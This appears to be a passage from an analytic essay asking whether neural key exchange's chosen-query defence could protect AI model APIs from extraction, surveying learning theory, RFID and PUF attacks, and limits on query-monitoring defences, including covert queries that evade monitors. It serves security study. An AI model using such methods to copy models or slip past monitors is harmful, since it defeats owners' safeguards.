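Klimov and colleagues raised a related point about random inputs in 2002. The inventors had argued that a limited number of outputs cannot determine a network's weights. Klimov and colleagues replied that Eve needs only the final weights, and that finding these is a different problem from finding the initial ones. They compared it to a point moving at random between two walls. An observer may never work out where the point started, but can still predict where it will be later. A large number of possible weight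 vectors at one moment is therefore weak evidence that the key is safe.

A leak does not necessarily expose the key, because even with random inputs, only the amount of computation needed to find the key protects it. The extra information from queries matters if it makes that computation much easier, and we cannot determine that by counting vectors.

Ruttor's thesis shows that knowing H, the size of Alice's local field, does not help Eve improve the geometric attack. In that attack, Eve corrects the hidden unit whose local field in her own network is closest to zero. Ruttor derived the probability that a unit is wrong given both Alice's field and Eve's, and found that it still falls steadily as Eve's field moves away from zero. The unit she already corrects is therefore still the one most likely to be wrong. The derivation does not cover methods that combine information from many queries.

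### Security against known attacks

The evidence for queries is simulations of three attacks (geometric, majority and genetic), curves fitted to the results, and an argument explaining the curves' shape. All three attacks come from work on exchanges with random inputs, and none uses the connection between a query and the sender's weights. Ruttor and colleagues acknowledged that a clever attack algorithm might still destroy the method's security. Ruttor added in the thesis that proving the security of such a method is hardly ever possible.

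This kind of evidence can quickly lose its value, as it did for a related protocol based on permutation parity machines. Each weight in these machines is a single bit that the partners draw from a longer secret string. In earlier tests on one version of the protocol, attacks that imitate the partners' networks succeeded at most once in 100,000 attempts. *Successful attack on permutation-parity-machine-based neural cryptography* (Seoane and Ruttor, 2011) then presented an attack that does not imitate the partners. In this attack, Eve keeps a probability for each secret bit and revises it after every output she hears, by generating random candidates and keeping those that would have produced the same output.

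This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in nearly all the tested settings with an even number of inputs per hidden unit, the usual choice, and in many of them it always succeeded. On average, Eve finished before the partners did. Making the networks larger did not help the partners. The low success rates in the earlier tests had shown only that one family of attacks was unsuitable.

Seoane and Ruttor thought tree parity machines would resist this kind of attack better. Their weights can take more values, so the attack would probably become exponentially harder with greater synaptic depth L, which sets the range of those values. They called this an open question and said that nobody had tested such an attack on tree parity machines. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the 2002 paper by Klimov and colleagues, which reports experiments in which a similar attack identified most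 of the final weights. Those experiments used a small L and random inputs, so they don't settle what happens at larger L or with queries.

By 2013 the protocol had many variants, and Lei, Liao and colleagues (2013), in *Two-layer tree-connected feed-forward neural network model for neural cryptography*, counted queries among the main attempts to strengthen the original. They judged that the tree parity machine with three hidden units was still the only suitable network, and that nobody had built a convincingly secure protocol on a different one. They called a protocol secure if the partners' effort grows only polynomially with L and no currently known attack is efficient. A protocol can therefore stop being secure if someone publishes a better attack. Cryptographers usually ask for more, such as a proof that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve a long-studied mathematical problem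 that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

By the end of 2025, neural key agreement protocols were still "not widely regarded as secure", according to Pleşa and colleagues, mainly because of the geometric attack. They tested this attack on the protocol in *Synchronization of Tree Parity Machines using non-binary input vectors* (Stypiński and Niemiec, 2021), which lets inputs take more than two values so that the partners finish sooner. Eve recovered 65% of the key on average, and all of it in the worst case.

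Pleşa and colleagues proposed a variant in which the partners stop as soon as enough of their weights match. Eve then recovered about 7% of the key on average and 27% at most. Neither test used queries, so the results are not direct evidence about the 2005 scheme. They do not claim that their variant is ready for use, and they describe proving security within a standard cryptographic framework as an open challenge for all neural key agreement protocols, among which they list the version with queries.

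## What learning theory says about who chooses the questions

A deployed model stays the same while it answers queries, unlike Alice's and Bob's networks, whose weights change as they exchange messages. Copying the model is therefore closer to a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, in which a learner tries to work out a fixed rule from the rule's outputs on particular inputs. Learning theorists measure how many outputs the learner needs, and that number can depend heavily on who picks the inputs.

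### Four ways to pick an input

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, treated the unknown rule as a set of possible inputs. In one example, each input is a pair of poker hands, and the set contains the pairs in which the first hand beats the second.

A learner with random examples does not choose its inputs. An outside process draws them from a fixed distribution, and the learner sees each one with its correct label. An unlucky draw can leave out something important, so theorists only require the learner to be "probably approximately correct". This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its final rule disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution.

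In a membership query, the learner picks an input and receives its one-bit label. The learner can base each choice on earlier answers and can pick inputs that would never occur in practice. Angluin pointed out that a realistic input, such as a simulated X-ray of a possible tumour, may be hard for a program to construct. This matters less at an API, which usually answers unrealistic inputs too.

In *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (1993), Goldman, Rivest and Schapire compared these two arrangements with two others. In one, a teacher who knows the rule picks inputs so that the learner makes few mistakes. In the other, an adversary who knows both the rule and the learner's algorithm tries to cause as many mistakes as possible.

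When the inputs in neural key exchange are random, Eve learns from random examples, whereas an imitator using an API can make membership queries, which means it chooses the inputs itself. When Alice uses her own weights to design an input, she acts as Bob's teacher and Eve's adversary at the same time. A model's owner who wanted to use her method would have to act as the imitator's adversary while still serving honest customers.

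### Finding a threshold

Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a secret threshold and "no" otherwise. A learner wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues use a problem like this in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) to explain why it helps a learner to choose its own queries.

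A learner who chooses the questions can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining interval each time. Ten questions leave an interval 1/1024 wide. A learner given random examples has to wait for points near the threshold. About one point in a thousand lands in the 0.001 just above it, and a 95% chance of getting at least one takes about 3,000 points. For a precision of ε, the number of chosen questions grows with log(1/ε) and the number of random examples with 1/ε. A precision of one in a million therefore takes 20 chosen questions but millions of random examples.

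If the owner picks the points, the result depends on what the owner wants. An owner who wants to help can show just two points, one just below the threshold and one just above, and the learner can place the threshold between them. But if the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the owner shows only points outside that range, the learner can't locate it any more precisely, however many points it sees.

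But some customers have real questions between 0.4 and 0.6. If customers' questions are spread evenly, the owner would have to turn away a fifth of them, and these are the questions customers are least able to answer by guessing. If the owner answers them, an imitator can ask the same questions.

Refusing fewer questions does not solve this, because a refusal also reveals information. If an owner refuses only the points within 0.001 of the threshold, each refusal reveals the threshold to within 0.001. If customers never ask about the range between 0.4 and 0.6, hiding it protects little of commercial value, because a copy that is wrong only there would serve them just as well.

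### How much an adversary gains

Goldman and colleagues analysed harder problems. In their setup, the learner eventually sees every input and the chooser controls only the order, which suits an API fairly well. The learner predicts each answer before seeing it, and the score is the number of wrong predictions.

One of their problems is to learn a ranking. In a tournament where every team plays every other and the higher-ranked team always wins, a gambler bets on each game without knowing the ranking. With n teams, a teacher can limit the gambler to n − 1 wrong bets by starting with the games between neighbours in the ranking. A gambler who picks the order of the games can limit the wrong bets to n. An adversary can force a number of wrong bets proportional to n log n, because it can always find a game for which either result leaves at least 3/11 of the remaining possible rankings open, and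 then make the gambler's bet wrong.

In their other problem, an allergist has n patients and m allergens and predicts which of two tests suits each patient for each allergen. The patients fall into k types, and patients of the same type react identically. The allergist has to learn each type's pattern, which can take k × m mistakes, and then work out the type of every other patient. If the allergist predicts by majority vote among the known types that still fit a patient, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so the allergist makes at most log₂k mistakes per patient, rounded down.

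The table applies their formulas to 1,000 teams, and to 100 patients with 50 allergens and eight types. Each figure is the worst-case number of mistakes.

| Who picks the order | Ranking | Allergy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 999 | 1,044 |
| Learner | 999 to 1,000 | 392 to 676 |
| Adversary | about 4,550 to 9,980 | 676, with unlimited computing time |

The teacher's figure for the allergy tests is higher than the learner's because Goldman and colleagues required it to hold for every learner that never contradicts what it has seen, including one that guesses badly. They did this to keep the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code beforehand.

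In the ranking problem, an adversary multiplies the mistakes by roughly five to ten, a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of teams. In the allergy problem, the factor is less than two if the allergist has unlimited computing time. If the allergist uses a simple, fast prediction method instead, the guarantee against an adversary weakens to about 2,270 mistakes. An adversary may therefore gain more from the learner's limited computing power than from controlling the order.

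In these problems, an adversary who must eventually show every input can therefore delay the learner by a modest factor. If the adversary may withhold inputs forever, it can defeat the learner completely, as in the threshold example. An owner who answers all honest questions is closer to the adversary who must show everything.

### Inputs near whose boundary?

Choosing the queries does not always help the learner either. If the model answers "yes" to a single string of n bits and "no" to all others, a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to identify the string, as Angluin proved. For 20 bits, that is over a million queries. Jagielski and colleagues found that some networks are exponentially hard to copy exactly for a similar reason, because they return zero outside a tiny region. But a copy that always answers "no" is right on almost every random input, so this difficulty protects only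 against an imitator who wants functional equivalence.

Many other rules have a decision boundary, a surface that separates inputs with one answer from those with the other. Wolfgang Kinzel, later one of the inventors of neural key exchange, studied such a rule with Pál Ruján in 1990. Their student network picked inputs close to its own decision boundary, where its answer was least certain, and learned faster than it did from random inputs. Halving the interval in the threshold example works the same way, because each question falls in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be.

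Alice's queries in neural key exchange also lie near a boundary, but the boundary is her own, and she already knows the answer. Ruttor and colleagues found that these queries slow Eve down. At first sight, choosing queries near one's own boundary seems to help the chooser, whether student or secret-holder.

The threshold example shows why an owner cannot rely on that. Points near the owner's boundary are the most informative a learner could receive, and two are enough to locate the threshold. An owner who wanted to hide a fixed threshold would withhold these points, but Alice deliberately sends them.

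As far as anyone knows, Alice's method works because of features that the threshold problem lacks: Eve never sees the hidden outputs, Alice's weights keep changing, and the attacks that Ruttor and colleagues simulated do not combine the information from all earlier inputs. If a model stays fixed and returns its answers openly, an imitator can store the answers to all queries near the boundary and use them together. An owner who chose queries as Alice does could then speed up the imitation.

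### Learning parity with noise

For some rules, losing the power to choose the questions appears to turn an easy learning problem into a practically impossible one. The standard example is the parity problem, in which the secret is a string of n bits. The model takes an n-bit input, counts the 1s at the positions where the secret has a 1, and outputs 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.

Parity is easy to learn from random examples if the answers contain no errors. Each example is a linear equation in the n secret bits, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve for the secret. Suppose instead that the model flips each answer with some fixed probability below one half, say 10%. If n is 1,000, the chance that 1,000 given equations are all correct is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Solving the equations normally involves adding them together, which makes errors more likely.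 The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of many is wrong almost half the time.

This is learning parity with noise, or LPN. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found an algorithm that is slightly faster than exponential. It runs in polynomial time only if the parity depends on very few of the n input bits, on the order of log n × log log n. Cryptographers assume, though nobody has proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still bases a hardness result on that assumption.

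A learner who chooses the inputs can easily overcome the noise. An input with a single 1 returns the secret's bit at that position, apart from the noise, so the learner can repeat the input and take the majority answer. For a 1,000-bit secret and 10% noise, asking about each position 21 times takes 21,000 questions and finds the entire secret more than 99% of the time. If a repeated input always returned the same wrong answer, the learner could instead compare answers on many different pairs of inputs that differ in one position, since the true answers in each pair differ only if the secret has a 1 there.

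Control over the questions therefore matters a great deal when the secret is a noisy parity, and some protocols for identifying cheap devices depend on this. But parity is an extreme case, because flipping a single relevant bit always reverses the answer, so a learner can infer little about one input from similar inputs. A useful image classifier usually gives similar pictures the same label, which is one reason people can train such classifiers from examples.

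### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner decides which inputs to have labelled. Machine-learning researchers developed it to reduce human labelling, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that it applies directly to model extraction. Any algorithm that learns a class of rules with q membership queries can also copy a model of that class with q queries to an API. They compared extraction to learning with membership queries because an imitator can send inputs that no honest customer would.

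Imitators can draw on decades of results from learning theory. Some concern halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of d input features with zero, as a hidden unit in a tree parity machine does. Learning such a rule to within an error of ε takes about d/ε random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner who can choose the examples needs closer to d × log(1/ε). Membership queries also help with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. For a broad family of these trees, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of inputs.

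Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed about 900 queries to copy most halfspaces, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices. The API returned only labels, without confidence values. They also applied the idea of Kinzel and Ruján's student to support vector machines, classifiers that can have a curved boundary. The imitator asked about inputs near the boundary of its current copy, which was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues.

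The same experiments tested whether an owner could take this advantage away. Flipping answers at random, with the same small probability for every input, raised the price of copying a halfspace about 40-fold, to $3.65. That is still trivial, and honest customers would get the wrong answers too. Making the errors depend on the input worked better against the known methods of choosing queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then found that an imitator could get around this defence by learning from random examples instead. They concluded that an owner might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

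Their theory assumes that the imitator knows what kind of model it is copying and that there is a known algorithm for learning that kind. Nobody has comparable bounds for large language models, so the figures for halfspaces are little help in estimating how many queries copying one would take. They do show that an owner who defends only against cleverly chosen queries may remain vulnerable to an easier attack.

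### Can the owner recognise an imitator's questions?

If choosing queries gives an imitator its advantage, an owner could monitor queries and block anyone whose questions don't look like those of honest customers. This wouldn't change the answers honest customers receive. Work in cryptography suggests that this defence cannot succeed in some cases.

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether a biologist working in a laboratory open to view could design experiments from which an onlooker would learn nothing useful. Because the onlooker always sees the results, Canetti and Karchmer settled for the slightly weaker goal that anything the onlooker can work out from the experiments, it could also have worked out from random examples. This helps only with problems that are hard to learn from random examples and easy to learn from chosen ones.

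They proved that such covert learning is possible for noisy parities, assuming that a low-noise version of LPN is hard. For polynomial-size decision trees, they needed the stronger assumption that LPN takes nearly exponential time. In both cases the learner's queries look random to any observer with realistic computing power, but the learner can extract more from the answers than it could from random examples.

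At an API, the learner is the imitator and the onlooker is the owner's monitoring software, so the imitator is the one who gains by choosing inputs that only it can fully use. Canetti and Karchmer showed that their method for learning noisy parities can also serve as a key-exchange protocol whose security follows from the hardness of LPN.

Karchmer, in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), turned this into a general limit on defences that only analyse the queries. Such a defence is "complete" if honest clients can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches imitators before they can copy the model. Karchmer proved that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound while meeting even a basic standard of completeness. The proof again assumes that LPN takes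 nearly exponential time to solve.

The theorem is a strong reason not to expect a universal detector, but several of its conditions are far from commercial practice. Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees applies to inputs made of independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A disguised query looks like such an input, which hides it only if honest queries look like that too. Customers of a language model send sentences, so a monitor would notice random bits at once. Karchmer extended the covert method to independent bits that are not equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only for rules that depend on very few of the bits. Words in a sentence are not independent, so neither result covers them.

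The theorem also allows any polynomial number of queries, while a real imitator pays for each one. It does not apply to owners who change the model's answers, charge more or check who their customers are.

An imitator may also have information that the monitor never sees. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), which is mainly about quantum data, gives a simple non-quantum example with parities. The learner gets public random examples, which an eavesdropper also receives, and has a private source that provides only rough averages. Finding the secret from the averages alone would take exponentially long. With both sources, the learner can find it quickly while limiting what the eavesdropper learns. An imitator with its own data is in a somewhat similar position, because its queries reveal only part of what it will use to train the copy.

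Outside these special cases, monitoring involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms. They studied attackers who send many similar queries to find an input that fools a classifier. An imitator can spread its questions more widely, so these limits do not carry over directly, but an owner who tightens a monitor to catch more imitators also risks blocking more customers.

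Karchmer's framework also shows that nobody can copy a model efficiently if a monitor forces every client to send queries that resemble random examples and the model is hard to learn from random examples. The second condition is hard to meet, because an owner who trained a model on examples has already shown that someone with enough data and computing power can learn a similar model that way. The imitator also gets the model's own answers as labels, and may need far fewer labels than the owner did, as in the tests by Jagielski and colleagues on photographs of house numbers.

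## Devices that answer only approved challenges

Random examples are enough to imitate most trained models, but engineers have tried to build cheap identification devices that resist imitation. To check such a device, a reader sends it an input, called a challenge, and examines the output, called the response. An imitator collects responses to make a counterfeit that passes the check.

### Noisy answers to random challenges

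In *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, Hopper and Blum (2001) described HB, a protocol that lets a person log in to a computer while a stranger watches. HB needs very little calculation. In *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols*, Juels and Weis (2005) saw that it would also suit radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the chips in fare cards and product labels. A tag costing five to ten cents had at most about 2,000 logic gates to spare for security, while a compact version of AES, a standard cipher, took about 5,000.

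The tag and the reader share a secret string x of k bits. They repeat these steps for a fixed number of rounds.

1. The reader sends a random k-bit challenge, a.
2. The tag computes a·x, the parity of the secret's bits at the positions where a has a 1.
3. With a fixed probability η, the tag deliberately flips this bit. It then sends the result.
4. The reader, which also knows x, checks whether the bit is right.

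At the end, the reader accepts the tag if it gave few enough wrong answers. Seurin (2008) lists typical settings for a later version of the protocol: a secret of about 250 bits, noise between 12.5% and 25%, 80 rounds, and up to 30 wrong answers allowed. With 25% noise, a genuine tag gets about 20 answers wrong and a counterfeit that guesses gets about 40 wrong. The counterfeit passes about once in 60 attempts. Making this rarer takes more rounds or a stricter limit that rejects more genuine tags.

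Someone who listens to these rounds collects random examples of a noisy parity, the learning problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

Juels and Weis pointed out that the protocol fails against an attacker who uses its own reader to choose the challenges, because repeating each challenge averages out the noise. With a 250-bit secret and 25% noise, the attacker can recover the whole secret with a probability above 99% in 13,750 rounds (55 for each of 250 challenges), about as many as a tag completes in 170 ordinary sessions. A listener who heard the same number of rounds with random challenges would still face the noisy parity problem, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from choosing the challenges.

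Adding noise is a poor remedy. The number of repetitions grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so raising the noise rate η from 25% to 45% makes the attack about 25 times as long. The extra noise also makes a genuine tag much harder to tell from a guesser.

### A second input from the tag

Juels and Weis's revised protocol, HB+, lets the tag supply part of the input. The tag and reader share a second secret, y. In each round, the tag picks a random string b and sends it to the reader, which replies with its challenge a. The tag then computes a·x and b·y, adds them (so that two 1s make 0), flips the result with probability η and returns it.

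An attacker can still repeat a, but b changes every time, so b·y flips the answer unpredictably. Removing this effect would require learning y from noisy parities of random strings, the same problem the listener faces. The tag's string b reveals nothing by itself because it is independent of both secrets, whereas Alice's queries in neural key exchange depend on her weights.

Juels and Weis proved that anyone who could query a tag and then impersonate it could also solve the noisy parity problem. Their proof covered sessions that run one after another. *Parallel and Concurrent Security of the HB and HB+ Protocols*, by Katz and Shin, extended it to sessions that overlap.

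The proof assumes an attacker who gathers information only from the tag. Juels and Weis defended this assumption for centrally run systems, such as casino chips or access cards, where a failed check would raise an alarm. Within months, Gilbert, Robshaw and Sibert (2005), in *An Active Attack Against HB+*, broke the protocol with an attacker who also learns from the reader. Their attacker sits between the two devices, alters the reader's challenges on the way to the tag and watches whether the reader still accepts. Each acceptance or rejection reveals something about x, and the effort grows only in proportion to the length of the secret. The attack doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover an attacker who sees the reader's decisions.

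Gilbert, Robshaw and Seurin proposed a successor in *HB#* in 2008. Three years later, in *Efficient Authentication from Hard Learning Problems*, Kiltz, Pietrzak and colleagues presented what they said was the first efficient protocol built from noisy parities that resists an attacker in the middle. HB still protects against listeners if the noisy parity problem is hard. HB+ also protects against attackers who query the tag, but only if they cannot both tamper with genuine sessions and learn the outcome.

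### Chips that race two signals

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a chip or other object whose responses depend on tiny random variations in manufacturing. Even the manufacturer cannot make a second chip with the same responses, so the chip can prove its identity without a stored key. However, software that predicts the chip's responses can imitate it just as well as a physical copy could.

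The arbiter PUF is a common design. Two electrical signals race through a row of stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the two paths cross at one stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs one bit that depends on which signal arrives first. The delays in the stages simply add up, so the response is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the weights w describe the chip's delays and anyone can calculate the values x (each +1 or −1) from the challenge. A hidden unit in a tree parity machine computes the same kind of function.

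Designers make the chip harder to model by running several such chains side by side and releasing only the product of their outputs. This design, called an XOR arbiter PUF, resembles a tree parity machine, except that the chip's delays stay essentially fixed.

In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues trained models on simulated challenge-response pairs. The table gives their results for chips with 64 stages. A feed-forward PUF uses the outcome of an early part of the race to set a later stage. A lightweight PUF is an XOR design that gives each chain a different version of the challenge.

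| Design | Pairs used | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR, 4 chains | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR, 5 chains | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours |
| XOR, 6 chains | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Lightweight, 5 chains | 300,000 | 99% | 13 hours |
| Feed-forward, 8 loops | 50,000 | 99.5% (best of 40 runs) | 47 minutes per run |

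An accuracy of 95% is enough for a counterfeit of the basic design, because a real chip repeats its responses only about 95% of the time when temperature and voltage vary. Halving the error rate takes about twice as many challenge-response pairs.

Unlike simulated chips, real ones follow the additive formula only approximately. Rührmair and colleagues therefore flipped some of the training responses for XOR chips, and found that training on three to four times as many pairs compensated for the errors. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later obtained very similar results from real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*.

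The challenges in these tests were random, so the attacker needed only to listen. The results therefore suggest that neural key exchange depends heavily on weights that keep changing. Releasing only the product of several hidden signs slows a listener down, but if the weights stay fixed, a listener with enough challenge-response pairs can still learn them.

### Picking the challenges or collecting more of them

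A designer can restrict which of an attacker's challenges a device answers, or how many. PUFs based on ring oscillators clearly show the effect of the first restriction. Each chip contains many small circuits that oscillate at slightly different frequencies. A challenge selects two of them, and the response indicates which is faster.

Predicting the responses means learning a ranking, as in the tournament problem of Goldman and colleagues. An attacker who picks the challenges can rank 1,024 oscillators by merge sort, using at most 9,217 comparisons, and then predict every response correctly. Rührmair and colleagues found that an attacker with random pairs needed 83,941 for 99% accuracy and 345,834, about two-thirds of all possible pairs, for 99.9%.

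Repeating a challenge also helps an attacker against XOR designs. When the two signals arrive almost together, either may win. A response that changes on repetition therefore shows that the chip's weighted sum is close to zero, which corresponds to a small local field in neural key exchange. Becker used this information in an attack presented in 2015.

| Target | Attacker picks or repeats challenges | Attacker sees only random challenges |
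|---|---|---|
| HB tag, 250 bits, 25% noise | about 14,000 answers | thought to be impractical |
| 1,024 ring oscillators | at most 9,217 answers | 83,941 for 99% accuracy |
| XOR PUF, 8 chains | 300,000 answers (128 stages) | 40 million answers (64 stages) |

The figures for the XOR PUF come from a comparison in *A Lockdown Technique to Prevent Machine Learning on PUFs for Lightweight Authentication* (Yu, Hiller and colleagues, 2016). They understate how much repetition helps the attacker, because the attacker who repeated challenges faced the larger chip. Without repetition, each extra chain multiplies the required number of pairs by about eight, according to Becker's figures for four to six chains, but Yu and colleagues report that the number hardly grows when challenges are repeated.

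Zhuang and Li (2024), in *A lightweight PUF-based authentication protocol*, designed a chip whose protection depends completely on answering only approved challenges. The chip accepts more challenge bits than it has stages and ignores the extra ones, whose positions are secret and differ from chip to chip. An attacker who can query the chip freely can find the ignored bits by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the response changes. An eavesdropper would have to wait for two random challenges that differ in a single bit. For a chip with 64 real bits and 20 ignored ones, Zhuang and Li calculated that the probability of finding such a pair among a million random challenges is below 2⁻⁴⁵. This rules out only one way of finding the bits, so for protection against machine learning in general, they rely on experiments and a proof that the ignored bits make the function highly non-linear.

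Preventing an attacker from choosing the challenges does not protect a plain arbiter PUF, because a few hundred random challenge-response pairs are enough to model it. The designer has to limit the number of pairs the attacker can collect.

### The lockdown protocol

Earlier PUF protocols generally let anyone query the chip, so nobody knew how many challenge-response pairs an attacker might collect. Yu and colleagues capped that number. Before a chip leaves the factory, the server sends it d different challenges, records each response and splits it into two parts, r₁ and r₂. A later check works as follows.

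1. The server sends the next unused challenge together with r₁.
2. The chip generates its own version of r₁ and compares the two. If they differ too much, it stops.
3. If they are close enough, the chip releases r₂, which the server compares with its record.

Each r₁ acts as a password for the matching r₂. An attacker can query the chip any number of times but learns nothing new unless the server has already released the right r₁. An attacker who eavesdrops on every genuine session gets only d responses.

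This version doesn't stop an attacker from replaying an old challenge and its r₁ to measure the same response many times. A second version prevents that by having the chip add a fresh random number to each challenge, much as the tag does in HB+, so neither side can fix the whole challenge. The server can't record responses to these challenges in advance, so it keeps a model of the chip instead. It trains the model before the chip is released, while it can still read each chain separately. The chip then permanently disables this access.

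Yu and colleagues considered chips with eight chains and sessions that each expose 2,000 response bits. If attackers can repeat challenges, the best known attack needs 300,000 challenge-response pairs, so a chip can safely take part in fewer than 150 sessions. Blocking repetition raises the number of pairs needed to 40 million and the limit to about 10,000 sessions.

Below the cap, an attacker should do no better than guess. Yu and colleagues tested this on XOR designs in which each chain receives its own challenge bits, as the hidden units of a tree parity machine do. They could model four chains with 9,000 pairs but not with 8,500, and five chains with 200,000 but not with 100,000. They could not model six chains with 16 million pairs. The attempts took more than 100 days in total. A threshold this sharp makes a cap effective, but where the threshold falls depends on the learning algorithm.

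One version of lockdown avoids this dependence by taking each response bit from the start-up value of a separate memory cell. If the cells are independent, even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the remaining bits from those already seen. However, the memory for 1,000 sessions takes up the space of about 960,000 logic gates, compared with about 1,000 for the chains of a four-chain XOR PUF.

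A cap alone cannot protect a function that is very easy to learn. The memory version exposes 640 bits per session. If a single-chain arbiter PUF exposed that many, a listener could build a model of it with 95% accuracy after one session.

### What has survived

By 2015, Becker had built a software clone of a commercial RFID tag that contained a PUF, and the test software accepted the clone as genuine. Most of what researchers knew about modelling attacks at that time still came from the 2010 paper, according to *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*. Delvaux's *Machine-Learning Attacks on PolyPUFs, OB-PUFs, RPUFs, LHS-PUFs, and PUF–FSMs* (2017) presented impersonation attacks on five more protocols built on arbiter PUFs.

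*TREVERSE* (2018) cites a survey in Delvaux's doctoral thesis, where Delvaux reports that modelling attacks had broken every scheme of this type except lockdown. Delvaux co-invented lockdown, but the result is plausible because lockdown limits the data available for learning, while the other schemes tried to make the chip harder to learn.

The cap still has to fall as machine-learning attacks improve. *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* reports 99% accuracy on noise-free data with up to 55% fewer pairs than earlier attacks. An improvement of that size would cut the safe number of sessions by about half. A chip already in use could have passed the new limit before anyone published the attack.

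Designs that rely on complexity alone have been broken within a few years. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, list one proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another that lasted from 2020 to 2024. They argue that new designs often look secure only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to them. They instead estimate, from the statistics of all possible chips, how well the observed challenge-response pairs determine the next response, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. They apply this method to the configurable tristate PUF, a newer design still considered secure at the start of 2026.

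### One verifier, and answers with no other use

Lockdown works because the server already has the response, from a record or a model of the chip. It can therefore send the first part to prove its identity, and the second part gives it no new information except that the chip is genuine. Customers of an API, by contrast, pay for answers they don't already have.

The server is also the only party that legitimately needs to query the chip, so the chip can refuse everyone else without turning away an honest user. The server doesn't need answers to particular challenges, so it can send random ones or successive numbers from a counter.

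An HB tag can answer wrongly a quarter of the time and still pass, because the reader checks only the total number of errors. Similarly, in one lockdown design with XOR chains, the server accepts a 1,280-bit response even if 407 bits are wrong, since a guesser would get about 640 wrong. This tolerance lets designers combine more chains, which makes the chip harder to model but also less reliable.

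Finally, a genuine server needs few sessions. Yu and colleagues suggest ten for a product that passes through a supply chain and 1,000 for a wristband at a multi-day conference. Once the chip has used up its quota, the owner replaces it with one that gives different responses, which makes any model of the old chip useless.

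## Where the comparison with a public API holds and where it fails

Unlike a chip that responds to a single server, an API has many customers, and its owner knows little about most of them. The argument for using Alice's method must depend on what an API has in common with neural key exchange.

The argument from analogy starts with six features of neural key exchange.

1. The attacker cannot choose the inputs.
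2. The honest partner has a hidden state of its own and adapts, so both sides move.
3. The contest ends when the partners match.
4. Only an exact copy counts as success.
5. Each answer reveals one bit.
6. The answers need not be useful to a stranger.

Under these conditions, Alice and Bob slow Eve by choosing the inputs. If an API is similar enough to their setting, a model's owner could slow an imitator the same way.

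Two searches of the research archive arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no work that applies neural key exchange to model APIs, though a proposal may exist elsewhere. Papers on tree parity machines, such as *Weight Equalization Algorithm for Tree Parity Machines* (2024), still treat them as a way to agree on a shared secret.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares extraction with attacks on block ciphers, which belong to another part of cryptography. Block ciphers encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, and an attacker may study one by submitting chosen messages and examining the results. The comparison is unfavourable to model owners because developers design models above all for accuracy, whereas a cipher designer's main goal is to resist such attacks.

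### Who chooses the inputs

At an API the customer writes the query, so anyone with an account can be an active attacker. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, the companies concentrated on the skills they wanted most, such as programming and the use of software tools.

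Ruttor and colleagues pointed out that Eve knows as much about Alice as Bob does. Bob's advantage is that he can influence the exchange. An imitator with an API account can choose its inputs and also has the same influence as any other customer, so it is in Bob's position rather than Eve's.

Choosing the inputs was not meant to stop an attacker whom Alice accepts as her partner. If Eve could impersonate Bob, she would agree on a key with Alice as quickly as he does. Ruttor noted that security against active attackers requires a separate way for the partners to authenticate each other.

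An owner could take back some control by refusing certain queries or allowing only those on a fixed list. But a customer who needs help with a particular contract can't use the answer to a different question. This problem doesn't arise in neural key exchange, where Bob has no question of his own and so loses nothing when Alice picks the input.

### Imitators who only listen

Some imitators may be in Eve's position after all. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described a large market in China for resold access to American models. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so a developer sends queries to a reseller's server, which forwards them through an account abroad and returns the answers. Resellers may charge as little as 10% of the official price.

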